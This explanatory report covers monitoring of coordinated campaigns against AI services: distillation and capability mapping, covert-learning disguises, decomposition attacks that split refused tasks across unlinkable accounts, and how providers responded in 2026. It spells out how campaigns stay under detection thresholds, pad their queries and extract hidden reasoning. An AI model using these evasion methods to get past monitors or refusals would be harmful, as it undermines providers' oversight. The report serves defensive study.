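Harmless groups of users can also look coordinated, such as a class with the same homework or a company that runs one script from several accounts. Khilar's central point is that a monitor can detect a campaign only if the campaign stands out more than the most coordinated of these groups. Khilar defines the benign-coordination barrier as the score that the week's most coordinated harmless group exceeds in only 1% of weeks. A provider can measure this barrier without having seen an attack.

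In a simulation with 100 accounts, one tight group of harmless users per window was enough to stop the monitor from detecting campaigns. This obstacle also changes over time. Khilar compared real weeks with versions in which the queries were shuffled among the accounts. The strongest shared pattern was 1.14 times as strong as in the shuffled versions in the weeks used for design, and 2.22 times as strong in the later weeks.

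If harmless groups sometimes behave exactly like a campaign, they limit how often any monitor can catch it. Let α be the monitor's false-positive rate, meaning the share of harmless weeks it flags, and let π be the share of harmless weeks that contain such a group. The monitor can catch the campaign in at most α/π of its active weeks. Suppose customers run a mathematics test from ten accounts in one harmless week out of ten, and someone mapping the model's abilities runs the same test in the same way. A monitor with a false-positive rate of 1% can catch the mapping in at most 10% of the weeks when it happens. Even if all the false alarms fell in the customers' weeks, the monitor would flag only a tenth of those weeks, and it would flag the attacker's weeks at the same rate because it can't tell them apart.

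When a campaign does differ slightly from ordinary traffic, a provider can gather evidence over several weeks. The average number of weeks needed is about:

ln(1/α) / *D*

*D* is the average evidence per week, which depends on how much the monitor's scores differ with and without a campaign. Suppose an alarm goes off in 1% of harmless weeks and 50% of weeks with a campaign. *D* is then 1.61, and with α at 1% the provider needs about three weeks. If the campaign sets off the alarm in only 5% of weeks, *D* falls to 0.041 and the time rises to about 112 weeks, so the attacker delays detection by more than two years but does not prevent it.

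An attacker who wants to stay hidden for a fixed time has to limit the number of useful questions. The hardest campaign to detect sends the same mix of questions as real users, with a slightly larger share of the useful ones. If a share *p* of ordinary questions is useful to the attacker, a campaign of *n* questions can include roughly this many extra useful ones before the best possible monitor would notice:

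√(2*p*(1 − *p*) *n* ln(1/α))

In WildChat, 1.48% of questions were useful for copying mathematical skill. Over twelve weeks at 1,640 questions a week, *n* is 19,680. Ordinary users would send about 291 useful questions among that many, and the attacker can add about 51. The number the attacker can add grows with the square root of *n*, so a campaign four times as long can add only twice as many, or about 103.

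This limit applies to an ideal monitor that already knows which accounts to watch. An attacker could instead make each account look like one of the few users who mostly ask about mathematics. Such users made up 0.25% of WildChat accounts, which would be 250 in a population of 100,000. Khilar estimates that an attacker could add only about 14 such accounts over twelve weeks before an ideal monitor could notice the increase.

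### Results on later weeks

The table shows Khilar's results for the 17 weeks not used in the design, as the share of tests in which the monitor raised an alarm. The attacker used 50 accounts in every test. The third version examines up to 20 groups instead of one.

| Traffic added to the week | First version | Hollowed selection | Several groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
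| Mathematics questions from a dataset | 86% | 100% | 97% |
| The same, half padded with real users' questions | 0% | 57% | 0% |
| Real users' questions with extra mathematics | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Harmless mathematics test from ten accounts | 87% | 100% | 97% |
| Harmless mathematics test from three accounts | 88% | 34% | 93% |

All three versions caught simple campaigns in 86–100% of tests, but only hollowed selection caught padded ones. It caught these in 50% to 96% of tests, depending on the random draw of queries, the encoder and whether the monitor examined all of a week's accounts or a sample. The false alarm rate was nearly twice the intended 1%, or about one false alarm a year.

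In the earlier weeks, when the first version raised an alarm, at least 94% of the accounts it flagged belonged to the attacker, but it flagged only 12–31% of the attacker's accounts. The flagged accounts are therefore a good place for a human reviewer to start, but banning only those accounts would leave most of the campaign running. An attacker could also choose which accounts to lose by giving the most distinctive questions to five of them. The first version then flagged those five and none of the other 45, while hollowed selection still flagged about half of the other 45.

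The detection rate also depends on the subject of the questions. In the earlier weeks, the first version caught 93% of campaigns that used generated mathematics questions, 62% of those that used programming questions and 1% of those that used a broad mix of instructions, which looked too much like ordinary traffic to stand out.

### Why evaluation looks like an attack

As mentioned earlier, harmless mathematics tests set off Khilar's monitor in 79–80% of weeks. That figure is for the first version in the weeks used for design, and the table shows that its rate was even higher in the later weeks. Tests that covered many subjects triggered it in only 2–7% of weeks, for the same reason that it missed broad copying campaigns.

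Khilar had expected the monitor to detect a pattern specific to copying, because collections of generated training questions cover one topic with few duplicates, whereas ordinary customers' scripts tend to repeat themselves. But when the simulated attackers sent exact repeats, detection fell only from 79% to 73%. Campaigns of human-written questions were even easier to catch than campaigns of generated ones. The monitor was detecting groups of accounts that asked about the same uncommon subject.

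A competitor mapping the model's abilities could send the same questions as these harmless groups. If one week in ten contained a customer's mathematics test, a monitor that flagged 80% of those weeks would raise false alarms in about 8% of all weeks. Including such weeks in the calibration would reduce the false alarms but also raise the threshold for detecting copying campaigns.

Capability mapping is probably harder to detect than copying because it takes fewer queries. An attacker who scores 400 answers can usually estimate a model's accuracy to within five percentage points, whereas a copying campaign may need thousands. Khilar's monitor covers only accounts with at least ten queries a week, so it could miss a short test spread over many accounts.

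### Small campaigns in large populations

In Khilar's main tests, the attacker controlled 14–50% of the accounts in each sample. An attacker with 50 accounts on a service with 100,000 would control only 0.05%. Khilar therefore combined accounts from different weeks into larger populations, and found no version that worked with an acceptable rate of false alarms when the attacker controlled 2.5% or less of the accounts.

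When Khilar gave the scoring step the attacker's accounts, they scored above the threshold even at a share of 0.5%. The monitor failed because it selected the wrong accounts, usually a harmless group with a stronger shared pattern. Examining several groups solved this for simple campaigns when Khilar set the threshold using the test data, which a provider couldn't do. With realistic thresholds, the false-alarm rate was at least 5%.

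Finding a campaign is much easier when some of the attacker's accounts are already known. If payment details or other evidence had identified 30% of them, searching for the most similar accounts recovered 96–100% of the campaign in populations of up to 10,000. This test was also somewhat favourable, because the search used the attacker's actual number of accounts.

Another weakness is that the monitor learns what is normal from past traffic, which may already include the attacker's. Hollowed selection caught 98% of campaigns that started suddenly, but 32% of those that grew gradually over the eight weeks before the test. For the version that examined several groups, detection fell from 89% to zero. A threshold set for 1% false alarms depends on the highest 1% of past scores, so the scores from a campaign that appears in more than 1% of the history can determine the threshold. Keeping an old,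 fixed record of normal traffic raised the first version's detection in the earlier weeks from 12% to 44%, but with false alarms in 5.2% of weeks.

Instead of relying on history, a provider could run an experiment that slows down a suspicious group in randomly chosen weeks and checks whether the work moves to other accounts. In Khilar's simulations, this caught every campaign that shifted its work. But in 82–98% of tests it also flagged harmless teams that shared a queue of work, and the experiment took twelve weeks.

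### What an undetected campaign can learn

A campaign that evades the monitor does less harm if it collects little of value. To measure that value, Khilar trained a small language model with almost no mathematical skill on the answers each campaign would have collected, then tested it on 400 mathematics problems.

| Campaign of 3,000 questions | Gain in percentage points | Share of the full gain |
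|---|---|---|
| Mathematics questions from a dataset | 10.4 | 100% |
| The same, half padded with real users' questions | 7.6 | 73% |
| Mathematics problems rewritten to sound like real users | 4.4 | 42% |
| Real users' questions with extra mathematics | 2.2 | 21% |

The last two campaigns evaded every version of the monitor, but no campaign that did so kept more than 42% of the full gain. The attacker struggled to find enough questions that were both useful and ordinary. Khilar used another small model to rewrite problems in the style of real users, but only 7.9% of the rewritten problems passed as genuine. A current frontier model would probably do much better.

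The 42% figure comes from one student model, one mathematics test and two training runs. A gain of 4.4 points is only about 18 problems.

Hiding a campaign doesn't reduce what the attacker gains if the student model already has the skill and only needs to learn how to present its answers. A slightly larger model gained 9.8 points from 100 mathematics questions and no more from 900, and padding made no measurable difference. The lifecycle benchmark by Liu and colleagues may include a similar case, in which a copy trained on 100 questions from the fixed pool averaged 60.7% on the six tests and one trained on 10,000 averaged 60.5%.

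Even a campaign that the monitor catches may already have given its operators much of what they wanted. Khilar's monitor typically caught the simple mathematics campaign in its first week, but the 1,640 answers collected by then were enough for a gain of 8.8 points, more than half the gain from 10,000 answers. With a stricter rule that limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1%, the first version needed three weeks, and the gain by then was 12.7 points.

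An attacker can also overcome the shortage of ordinary-looking questions by running a service with real customers and forwarding their requests to the model. Companies have reported campaigns of this kind, but Khilar did not simulate one. If the forwarded requests have the same pattern as ordinary users' requests, the α/π limit applies, and no monitor that uses only the queries can reliably distinguish the two.

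## What no monitor can detect from the queries alone

Some of the monitors described so far failed because of weak encoders or too little history, and better engineering may fix that. Other failures would remain however well a monitor analyzed the queries. An attacker can sometimes disguise queries so thoroughly that telling them from harmless ones would require breaking a code. An attacker can also divide a task among accounts that nobody can link, so that the service's records look the same whether the answers reach one person or several strangers.

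### Hiding a question among random ones

*Covert Learning* (Canetti and Karchmer, 2021) describes a method meant to protect honest researchers. In its example, a biologist tests molecules in a laboratory where anyone can watch, and wants to learn how a molecule's structure affects its activity without teaching the onlookers anything. Canetti and Karchmer point out that the same method would let someone copy a model through a service that monitors every query.

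The method relies on a puzzle in which a machine has *n* switches, but only a hidden set of them affects its output. The machine returns 1 if an odd number of the switches in that set are on and 0 otherwise, but random errors sometimes flip the answer. Someone who can choose the settings can quickly find the hidden set by turning on one switch at a time, repeating each test, and taking the majority answer.

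Someone who sees only the answers to random settings has a much harder task. Without errors, row reduction would solve the puzzle, as it does for an auditor of sums. But subtracting one row from another combines their errors, and after enough subtractions the results are useless. Cryptographers call this problem learning parity with noise, and they assume that no efficient algorithm solves it. According to the MIT course notes *Lecture 19* (Ozer and Yun, 2026), the fastest known algorithm dates from 2001 and takes about 2^(*n*/log *n*) steps for *n* switches, or roughly 2¹⁰⁰ steps for 1,000 switches.

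A covert learner starts by sending random settings and recording the answers. To ask a real question, the learner secretly combines a few of those settings, so that a switch is on if it was on in an odd number of them. The learner then flips a few switches at random and combines the result with the question. In the example below, the first and third of four switches matter. The learner wants to know whether the first one matters, so the real question is 1000.

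| Step | Setting | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| First random setting, sent openly | 0110 | 1 |
| Second random setting, sent openly | 1011 | 0 |
| The two combined, in private | 1101 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| Second switch flipped, in private | 1001 | |
| Combined with the real question and sent | 0001 | 0 |

The two random settings together give 1 and the disguised query gives 0. They differ, so the first switch matters. The random flip didn't affect the result because the second switch isn't in the hidden set, but flipping the third would have made the result wrong.

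An observer could try every combination of four switches, but with 1,000 switches, anyone who could tell the disguised queries from random ones could also solve the noisy puzzle.

The disguise requires many more queries because each decoded answer is right only slightly more than half the time. The learner therefore repeats every question with new disguises and takes the majority answer. With the error rates in this construction, getting 99% of 1,000 switches right would take about 18,500 rounds of 2,000 queries, or 37 million queries in all, compared with a few thousand without the disguise.

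Formally, learning is covert if an efficient program given only random examples could produce a record that no efficient observer can distinguish from the real one. The observer then learns nothing from the real record that it couldn't have learned from random examples.

Canetti and Karchmer extended the method to decision trees, which are flowcharts that check one feature of the input at a time until they reach an answer. The learner uses disguised queries to find small groups of features whose parity matches the tree's answer unusually often, then combines these groups into a copy. The proof requires the stronger assumption of subexponential hardness, meaning that the puzzle is too hard even for an algorithm allowed somewhat more than 2^√*n* steps. For 1,000 switches, 2^√*n* is about 2³² steps, far fewer than the fastest known algorithm needs.

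### Why the monitor would have to break the code

Karchmer worked out what this means for monitors in *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (2023). An observational defence, such as PRADA, checks the distribution of a client's queries for signs of copying. It is complete if honest clients can use the model freely, and sound if it detects and stops clients who try to copy the model.

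Admitting only clients whose queries look random may not protect a model, even one that can't be copied using random queries alone, because queries that look random to the monitor may still be carefully chosen. Karchmer proved that if a polynomial-size decision tree can compute the model, no efficient observational defence can be sound and meet even a basic form of completeness, unless the subexponential assumption is false.

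A monitor that could detect covert learners could also distinguish their disguises from random noise, which is assumed to be hard. Suppose a monitor blocks 1% of clients who send truly random queries but 50% of covert learners. Someone could take strings that are equally likely to be disguises or noise, combine them with a learner's questions, and run the monitor on the result. Noise stays random when combined with the questions, so the monitor would block it only 1% of the time, whereas it would block disguised questions 50% of the time. Guessing "disguise" whenever the monitor blocks and "noise" otherwise would be right about 75% of the time, which contradicts the hardness assumption. The monitor must therefore block covert learners about as rarely as it blocks honest clients, and the learners it doesn't block obtain a copy of the model.

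### How much of this applies to language models

The theorem's least doubtful assumptions are that the noisy puzzle is hard and that the monitor is efficient. Nobody has proved that the puzzle is hard, but the known algorithms are far too slow to solve it, and any monitor a provider could practically run is efficient in the theorem's sense.

The argument also assumes that honest traffic looks random, which is a poor fit for language models. Random bits are a plausible input for a model that takes a list of yes-or-no features, but random words would stand out at once in a chatbot's traffic. Karchmer extended covert learning to inputs whose features are independent but not equally likely, but the extension works only for functions that depend on very few features, roughly ten out of 1,000. The words in a sentence are also far from independent.

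No one has shown that a small decision tree can compute what a large language model does. The theorem also can't extend to every neural network, because some networks can't be copied efficiently through queries, with or without a monitor, as Ozer and Yun note. These networks compute functions whose outputs no efficient observer can tell from random ones. They are specially constructed, though, and copying campaigns do transfer useful skills from real language models.

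Covert learning is also unnecessary when random examples are enough to learn from, because a copier can just send random queries. Something similar is true of language models. Ordinary mathematics questions transferred a good deal of skill in Khilar's tests, and a campaign that imitates the normal mix of questions needs no cryptography.

The definition of covert learning gives the simulating program the number of queries the learner sent, so covert learning doesn't hide volume. A quota would stop a client who needs 37 million queries, but without one the attack works even from a single account under a verified name.

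*Covert Quantum Learning* (Anand, Caro and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers have found few new algorithms in the 2021 model, perhaps because it needs hardness assumptions and has such strict requirements. The paper avoids the assumptions by giving the learner a second, private source of information. In its introductory example, an error-free version of the switch puzzle, a learner with 1,000 switches could collect 990 independent examples in public. This leaves 1,024 possible hidden sets, and the learner uses the private source to find the right one. An observer can only guess, with a 1 in 1,024 chance of being right, regardless of computing power.

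### When the records do not show who shares the answers

An attacker who splits a task among accounts combines the answers somewhere the service can't see. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun and colleagues examine what this means for a monitor that has the full history of requests, all the account, timing and routing data, and unlimited computing power. The monitor can even identify exactly which piece of a prohibited task each request would supply, but not who will combine the answers.

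The service can observe only linkable groups, which are sets of requests it can connect to each other. But an attack succeeds when one access coalition, meaning a party that pools the answers it receives, has every piece of a task.

Suppose three unconnected accounts each request one of a task's three pieces. As in the two worlds described earlier, one attacker may control all three accounts or they may belong to strangers, and the records are identical either way. The monitor receives the same first request in both worlds, so it makes the same decision, provided any random choice comes out the same way. The history therefore stays identical, and the second and third decisions match for the same reason. If the monitor releases all three answers, an attack succeeds in one world and nothing bad happens in the other. Blocking everything prevents the attack, but the monitor still can't tell which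 world it is in.

Further analysis of the same records can't help a monitor distinguish an attacker from a benign user who sends identical requests. The monitor could compute similarity scores, draft the answers, summarise the history or ask another model for a second opinion, but each method would give the same result for both users. Reading a draft answer may show that it reveals more than the request suggested, but not where the answer will go.

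Real attackers may be careless enough to reuse phrases or send all the pieces within minutes, and the monitor can use such clues. The example of the two worlds shows that records can be identical, but it doesn't establish how often this happens.

### What it costs to block a piece

A provider that can't identify the attacker can still block some requests for a piece and accept that most of the people it turns away are harmless. Sun and colleagues calculated how much protection this can buy, under four assumptions:

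1. The attacker requests each piece once and doesn't react to a block.
2. The attacker can complete a task only with the listed pieces.
3. No piece belongs to more than one task.
4. Among all the requests for a piece, each is equally likely to be the attacker's, given everything the monitor can observe.

For each task, take the piece with the fewest harmless requests, and add up those numbers to get *D*. Let *B* be the number of harmless requests for the pieces that the provider is willing to block on average. The lowest achievable success rate for attacks on the least protected task is:

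attack success = max(0, 1 − *B*/*D*)

Suppose one task has three pieces that receive 25, 40 and 60 harmless requests, and another has two that receive 75 and 90. *D* is then 25 + 75 = 100. If the provider is willing to block ten harmless requests on average, attacks still succeed 90% of the time. The best policy is to block every request for the least popular piece of each task with a probability of 10%, and otherwise block nothing. The provider should make one random choice for both tasks. With separate choices, each task would still have 10% protection, but someone who attempted both would complete at least one 99% of the time.

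No monitor can do better, because it can't distinguish the attacker's request from harmless requests for the same piece. If it blocks the attacker's request with a probability of 10%, it must also block each of those harmless requests with a probability of 10%. Choosing the least popular piece keeps the number of harmless requests blocked as low as possible.

Sun and colleagues' main collection of 91 tasks had 11,393 harmless requests for the same 365 pieces, and *D* was 1,998, so stopping every attack would mean blocking 17.5% of the harmless requests. A provider willing to block only 1%, or about 114, would still face an attack success rate of at least 94.3%.

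The third assumption makes this somewhat pessimistic, since blocking a piece that several tasks share stops them all. When 80% of the pieces were shared, the loss from stopping every attack fell from 17.5% to 13.4%. The loss is also small when hardly anyone else wants one of the pieces, because *D* is then small.

### Familiar customers and second attempts

The fourth assumption fails if harmless requests come from familiar customers and the attacker uses new accounts, and this helps the defender. Suppose one established customer makes all the harmless requests for a piece. The monitor can block the first request from any new group and allow later ones. It then wrongly blocks only one harmless request per task, or 91 of the 11,393 (0.8% instead of 17.5%). Every attack fails if the attacker tries only once.

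Most arrangements fall between these extremes. Sun and colleagues simulated 800 random ways of grouping the harmless requests. With a 1% limit on wrongful blocks, attackers' median success rate was 80%, and nine-tenths of the results lay between 36% and 91%.

Retries remove much of the benefit. A new customer whose request is blocked will probably try again, and so will an attacker. If the monitor allows the second attempt, both get through. To stop an attacker who will try up to *R* times, the monitor has to block all *R* attempts, and it has to do the same to harmless users whom it can't tell apart from the attacker. Let β be the share of harmless requests that the provider is willing to block, including retries, and let *d* be the share it would have to block to stop every one-attempt attack. The formula becomes:

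attack success = max(0, 1 − β / (*d*(*R* − (*R* − 1)β)))

With familiar customers, *d* is 0.8%. If β is 1%, attacks never succeed with one attempt, but they succeed 37% of the time with two and 92% with sixteen.

Part of this increase depends on how the provider counts the harmless users it blocks. If it counts each one once, no matter how many times it blocks them, the formula no longer depends on the number of attempts. The provider could then keep its protection by denying those users every time they ask.

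A less consistent monitor does worse. If it lets through 20% of requests for a piece at random, ten attempts raise the attacker's chance of getting that piece from 20% to 89%.

Decisions to allow or block queries also help the attacker more than the provider. The attacker learns what gets through, but the provider can't tell from a block alone whether it stopped an attacker or a harmless user. In Sun and colleagues' simulations, attackers who adapted to the decisions had a median success rate of 99.4%, compared with 47.2% for attackers who never changed their approach.

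### A test of ten policies

Sun and colleagues then tested ten policies on programming tasks that language models refuse when asked directly. One policy applied no defence, eight were monitors that a provider could build, and one was given exact information about which piece each request would supply. For each piece, the researchers rotated which request belonged to the attacker and left everything the monitor could observe unchanged.

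Each policy could block at most 1% of the harmless requests for the same pieces and 0.5% of ordinary, unrelated requests. The table gives results for six of the policies when the attacker tried each piece once. "Familiar" tasks resemble those used to train or adjust the monitors, and "new" tasks come from groups not used for either.

| Policy | Attacks that succeed, familiar tasks | Matching harmless requests blocked | Attacks that succeed, new tasks | Matching harmless requests blocked |
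|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| TwinGate | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Suspicious clusters sent to a judge | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Running summary read by a judge | 97.6% | 0.6% | 2.5% | 64.7% |
| Requests matched to a list of known pieces | 93.9% | 1.4% | 83.5% | 4.6% |
| Exact record of pieces, shared by all users | 0% | 22.3% | 0% | 25.5% |

No policy that stayed within both limits stopped a useful share of attacks. On familiar tasks, the best of these policies still let 97.6% of attacks succeed. On new tasks, all of them let at least 99% succeed. In a further test with many harmless requests for the same pieces, a second attempt raised the attack success rate to 100%.

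TwinGate and the cluster monitor blocked nothing because no useful threshold met both limits. When TwinGate had to meet only the 1% limit, the thresholds that blocked anything also blocked 43–63% of ordinary traffic. This version of TwinGate read only the first few per cent of each long request. Fixing that made it better at recognising the pieces, but almost every request still had a near-identical match in its memory, so similarity couldn't separate attackers from anyone else.

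Five of the eight scoring methods gave a request for a piece of an attack a higher score than an ordinary request at least 96.9% of the time. But the monitors could barely separate attackers' requests from matching harmless ones. Across 1,381 threshold settings on the new tasks, the median monitor blocked the attackers' requests only 1.03 times as often.

The monitors did better when few harmless users wanted the same pieces. With one matching harmless request for each of the attacker's, the running-summary monitor kept attack success on new tasks to 40% without exceeding either limit, but attack success rose to 84% with five attempts.

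An accidental clue in the test data made a simple word-matching monitor look better than it was. Every matching harmless request began with the same 162 characters, which the original attack requests lacked, so the monitor could separate the two types almost perfectly. Its performance fell to chance once the researchers removed the shared text. Rotating the attacker's role had already kept this clue out of the main results.

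That rotation also makes the fourth assumption true throughout the test, so the test can't show how often it holds in real traffic. No public data show how many attackers pool answers across accounts or how many of them a provider could link. The harmless requests were artificial rewrites, all the tasks involved programming, and the judges were small models. Better judges would recognise more pieces, but even with perfect recognition, the policy had to block more than a fifth of the matching harmless requests.

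### Why an AI service can't treat everyone as one user

A database operator can avoid the linkage problem by keeping a single log for all users. Researchers then lose some answers, but a hospital with a known set of users may accept that loss.

The last policy in the table does the same for an AI service by keeping one record of every piece released to any user and blocking any request that would complete a task. This stops every attack, but requests from unrelated users also count toward completing a task. If one person asks for the first of three pieces in January and another asks for the second in March, nobody can get the third after that. On a busy service, this would soon happen for every task on the list. A hostile user could also cause it deliberately by requesting all the pieces but one.

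A monitor blocks some harmless requests because it must decide before later requests arrive, as an online auditor does. On the familiar tasks, the shared record blocked 22.4% of matching harmless requests in a single run that included all of them. A policy given every request in advance would have needed to block only 17.1%.

Requests for these pieces made up 0.061% of harmless traffic in one of the simulations, so a policy that blocked a quarter of them would refuse only about 155 of every million harmless requests. But the same programmers would be refused repeatedly, and the simulation protected only 23 tasks. A real provider would need to protect many more. It would also have to judge which piece each request supplies, whereas the policy in the test had exact information about this.

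Keeping a separate record for each linkable group blocked no harmless requests in the test, but attackers who used a new account for every piece of the attack always succeeded.

### Evidence from outside the requests

Sun and colleagues conclude that a working defence needs information that isn't in the requests, or some control over what people can do with the answers.

Reliable information about which requests share their answers would help most. For comparison, the researchers included a policy that had this information. It blocked only the piece that would have completed an attacker's task, so it stopped every attack and turned away no harmless users. Payment records, reputation and privacy-preserving credentials could bring a provider closer to this, but they all make access harder for some honest people.

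A provider could also charge for new identities or limit repeated attempts, but the simulated attackers needed few accounts. With up to five attempts per piece, they used an average of 3.5 accounts per task with no defence and 5.4 against the strictest buildable monitor. At $100 per new identity, a task would cost only about $350 to $540. The same charge would add $100,000 to a copying campaign that used 1,000 accounts. Computing puzzles like those Dziedzic and colleagues designed would have even less effect on a split-up task, because they become harder only as an account's estimated leakage grows, and each of these accounts might send a single ordinary request.

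With scoped authorisation, the provider would approve particular customers, such as a security company, for the capabilities their staff need. The provider could then recognise harmless requests by the account that sent them, and refuse the same requests from unknown accounts. People without an approved employer or purpose would lose access to those capabilities.

The remaining option is to control how people use the answers. For example, a coding service could run the model's programs inside its own closed environment and return only the results, so that customers couldn't assemble the pieces elsewhere. This might suit companies that use an AI agent to complete a job, but not someone who needs to read the code or run it on their own computer.

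## How providers respond to coordinated campaigns

AI companies already hold some of this outside evidence, such as payment records and network addresses, and in 2026 they began to describe how they use it. Nearly everything they have published is about distillation campaigns. Most of the figures come from the companies themselves, which found, counted and attributed the campaigns, and which compete with the firms they accuse.

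### The campaigns of 2026

In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't offer commercial access to Claude in China, so the campaigns used proxy services that resell access. These services spread traffic over many accounts and replace any that Anthropic bans. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers.

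A typical prompt told Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its findings with real data and complete reasoning, a request any company might send. According to Anthropic, the pattern became clear when variations of the prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

The MiniMax campaign was the largest of the three, with more than 13 million exchanges, and Anthropic detected it while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, the operators redirected nearly half their traffic to it within 24 hours. A simultaneous switch by many accounts suggests that one party controls them, although many honest customers also switch models on release day.

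Anthropic later accused Alibaba of a bigger campaign. Freifeld (2026), in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, describes a letter alleging 28.8 million exchanges from late April to early June. In September, Anthropic published a longer report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). By then it attributed 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*. The two periods overlap, so the totals can't be added. Anthropic has accused seven companies, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026).

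The same month, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an attempt to extract the reasoning, hidden from users, that its models write before they answer. Johnson's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) reports that the activity grew from a low level on 1 July to 15,000 suspicious users by 28 July, when OpenAI says it stopped the operation.

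| Reported by | Company accused | Period | Scale | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax | Not stated | 16 million exchanges, 24,000 accounts | About 670 in total |
| Anthropic, June (Freifeld) | Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million exchanges, 25,000 accounts | About 26 a day |
| Anthropic, September (The Jerusalem Post) | Alibaba | Busiest day, May to July | Nearly 3 million exchanges, 3,500 accounts | About 850 a day |
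| OpenAI, September (Johnson) | Moonshot, for a core group of users | 24 and 25 July | 16,000 prompts, 4,000 users | 2 a day |

A monitor that counts requests per account might notice an account that sends 850 a day, but not one that sends two. Most of these campaigns were still very large in total. Alibaba's alleged campaign in the spring sent about 4.5 million exchanges a week, about 2,700 times as many as the campaigns Khilar simulated. Providers can only report the campaigns they find, so these cases are little help in estimating how often they miss small ones.

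Some attributions have more support than others. Anthropic says technical data sent with the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and the timing of MiniMax's campaign matched the company's public product plans. Its post describes this evidence but doesn't include the underlying records. OpenAI said people working on behalf of Moonshot were behind a core group of the July accounts, but that it was unclear whether all the activity was related. Johnson notes that OpenAI gave no technical evidence for this and declined to say more "for security reasons". Johnson asked Moonshot for comment, but the article, published the same day as OpenAI's post, contains no reply.

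The US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made broader accusations in September. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. It alleges that these companies extracted billions of tokens (words or parts of words) from American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation is the core of how they develop AI.

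Some of the advisory's details are inconsistent. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in the second half of 2025, too late to train R1, which the advisory dates to early 2025. DeepSeek kept updating V3, so the error may be in the dates rather than the accusation.

### Linking accounts and checking identities

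A provider can't recognise a split-up task without some evidence of who shares the answers, as the example of the two worlds showed. Database operators also needed to identify their users, because keeping a separate log for each user and limiting the overlap between queries fail when people cooperate. Identification is harder for an AI company, which sells access to strangers, than for a hospital that could ask each researcher for identification.

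Anthropic linked the DeepSeek accounts through shared payment methods, coordinated timing and identical traffic patterns. Moonshot's accounts were harder to connect because they included several types and reached Claude by different routes.

The NSA, CISA and FBI advisory suggests that providers also look for accounts that use far more than their subscription would normally support, new accounts that immediately reach their usage limit, and individual customers with the traffic of a large company. These checks don't require reading conversations, but they would all miss a user who sends two prompts a day. Requests are also harder to link when they arrive through a reseller. According to the advisory, some services that combine access to several models automatically obscure the data that would identify their users.

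Identity checks make new accounts harder to get. Anthropic strengthened its checks for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which it says were the routes most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. OpenAI also tightened its sign-up controls.

### Sharing evidence between companies

An attacker who uses several providers leaves each with only part of the evidence. Anthropic therefore shares technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. It says industry partners saw some of the same actors on their platforms. OpenAI shared information about the July campaign with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

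Competition law may discourage rivals from cooperating in this way. According to RANE (2026), a risk intelligence firm, Anthropic has asked Congress to clarify antitrust rules so that American AI companies can share information about distillation.

With differential privacy, organisations can publish statistics about the same people without coordinating, but AI companies have no equivalent technique for knowledge that a customer assembles from several models.

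### Withholding the model's reasoning

Distillers particularly want a model's reasoning, because it shows a second model how to reach an answer. 许 (2026) reports in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* that, in an Anthropic test on a coding benchmark, a model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4%, and one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. OpenAI also found exact reasoning more useful than summaries in coding and defensive security, according to O'Shei (2026) in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*.

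Hiding a model's reasoning from all users is a form of restriction, the database method of refusing a whole class of questions. It works even when the provider cannot link related queries. It also gives the provider something fairly definite to protect, since the hidden text exists before anyone tries to extract it, whereas nobody can list all the information about fraud that could be extracted from a model.

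The model still needs its hidden reasoning to continue a conversation, so users may find ways to make it repeat that text. The July campaign did this by moving encrypted reasoning from one conversation to another, which OpenAI has since blocked. If someone now edits an earlier message, OpenAI's system drops the reasoning that followed it.

Anthropic bars accounts created after 31 August 2026 from editing the conversation history at all if they connect their own software to Claude Fable 5.1 or Claude Opus 5.5. Older Claude models can't read the reasoning of newer ones, and only the organisation that made a request to Claude Sonnet 5.5 can use the resulting reasoning.

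Both companies also run classifiers to detect attempts to extract the reasoning. OpenAI's classifiers also check the instructions that a model sends to outside tools, because reasoning could leave the system that way.

### Altering the answers

The NSA, CISA and FBI advisory recommends subtly changing the answers that suspected distillers receive, to make the answers less useful as training material. This resembles perturbation, the addition of noise to database answers. But an operator who uses differential privacy adds noise to everyone's answers and can publish how much, so honest users can allow for it. Under the agencies' proposal, only suspects would get altered answers, and the provider would not tell them.

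According to the same advisory, the accused companies have sophisticated methods of checking answers for such countermeasures. A change would therefore have to be large enough to spoil the training but small enough to escape those checks. In February, Anthropic said it was developing ways to make its models' output less useful for distillation without making the service worse for legitimate customers. It did not say how these methods would work.

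### Bans, limits and charges

Dobkin and colleagues' results imply that a hospital could protect its records by cutting each user off after nine questions, provided users didn't cooperate with each other. Bans and usage limits work similarly and are also weak against users who cooperate.

许 reports that Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts connected with distillation, some less than two hours after they started. An automated summary from DoNews, *OpenAI发布对抗性蒸馏防御措施，推理链提取成功率大幅下降* (2026), reports that OpenAI bans between several thousand and tens of thousands of such accounts a week. But Just Security reports that in the campaigns Anthropic described in February, new accounts replaced the banned ones within hours.

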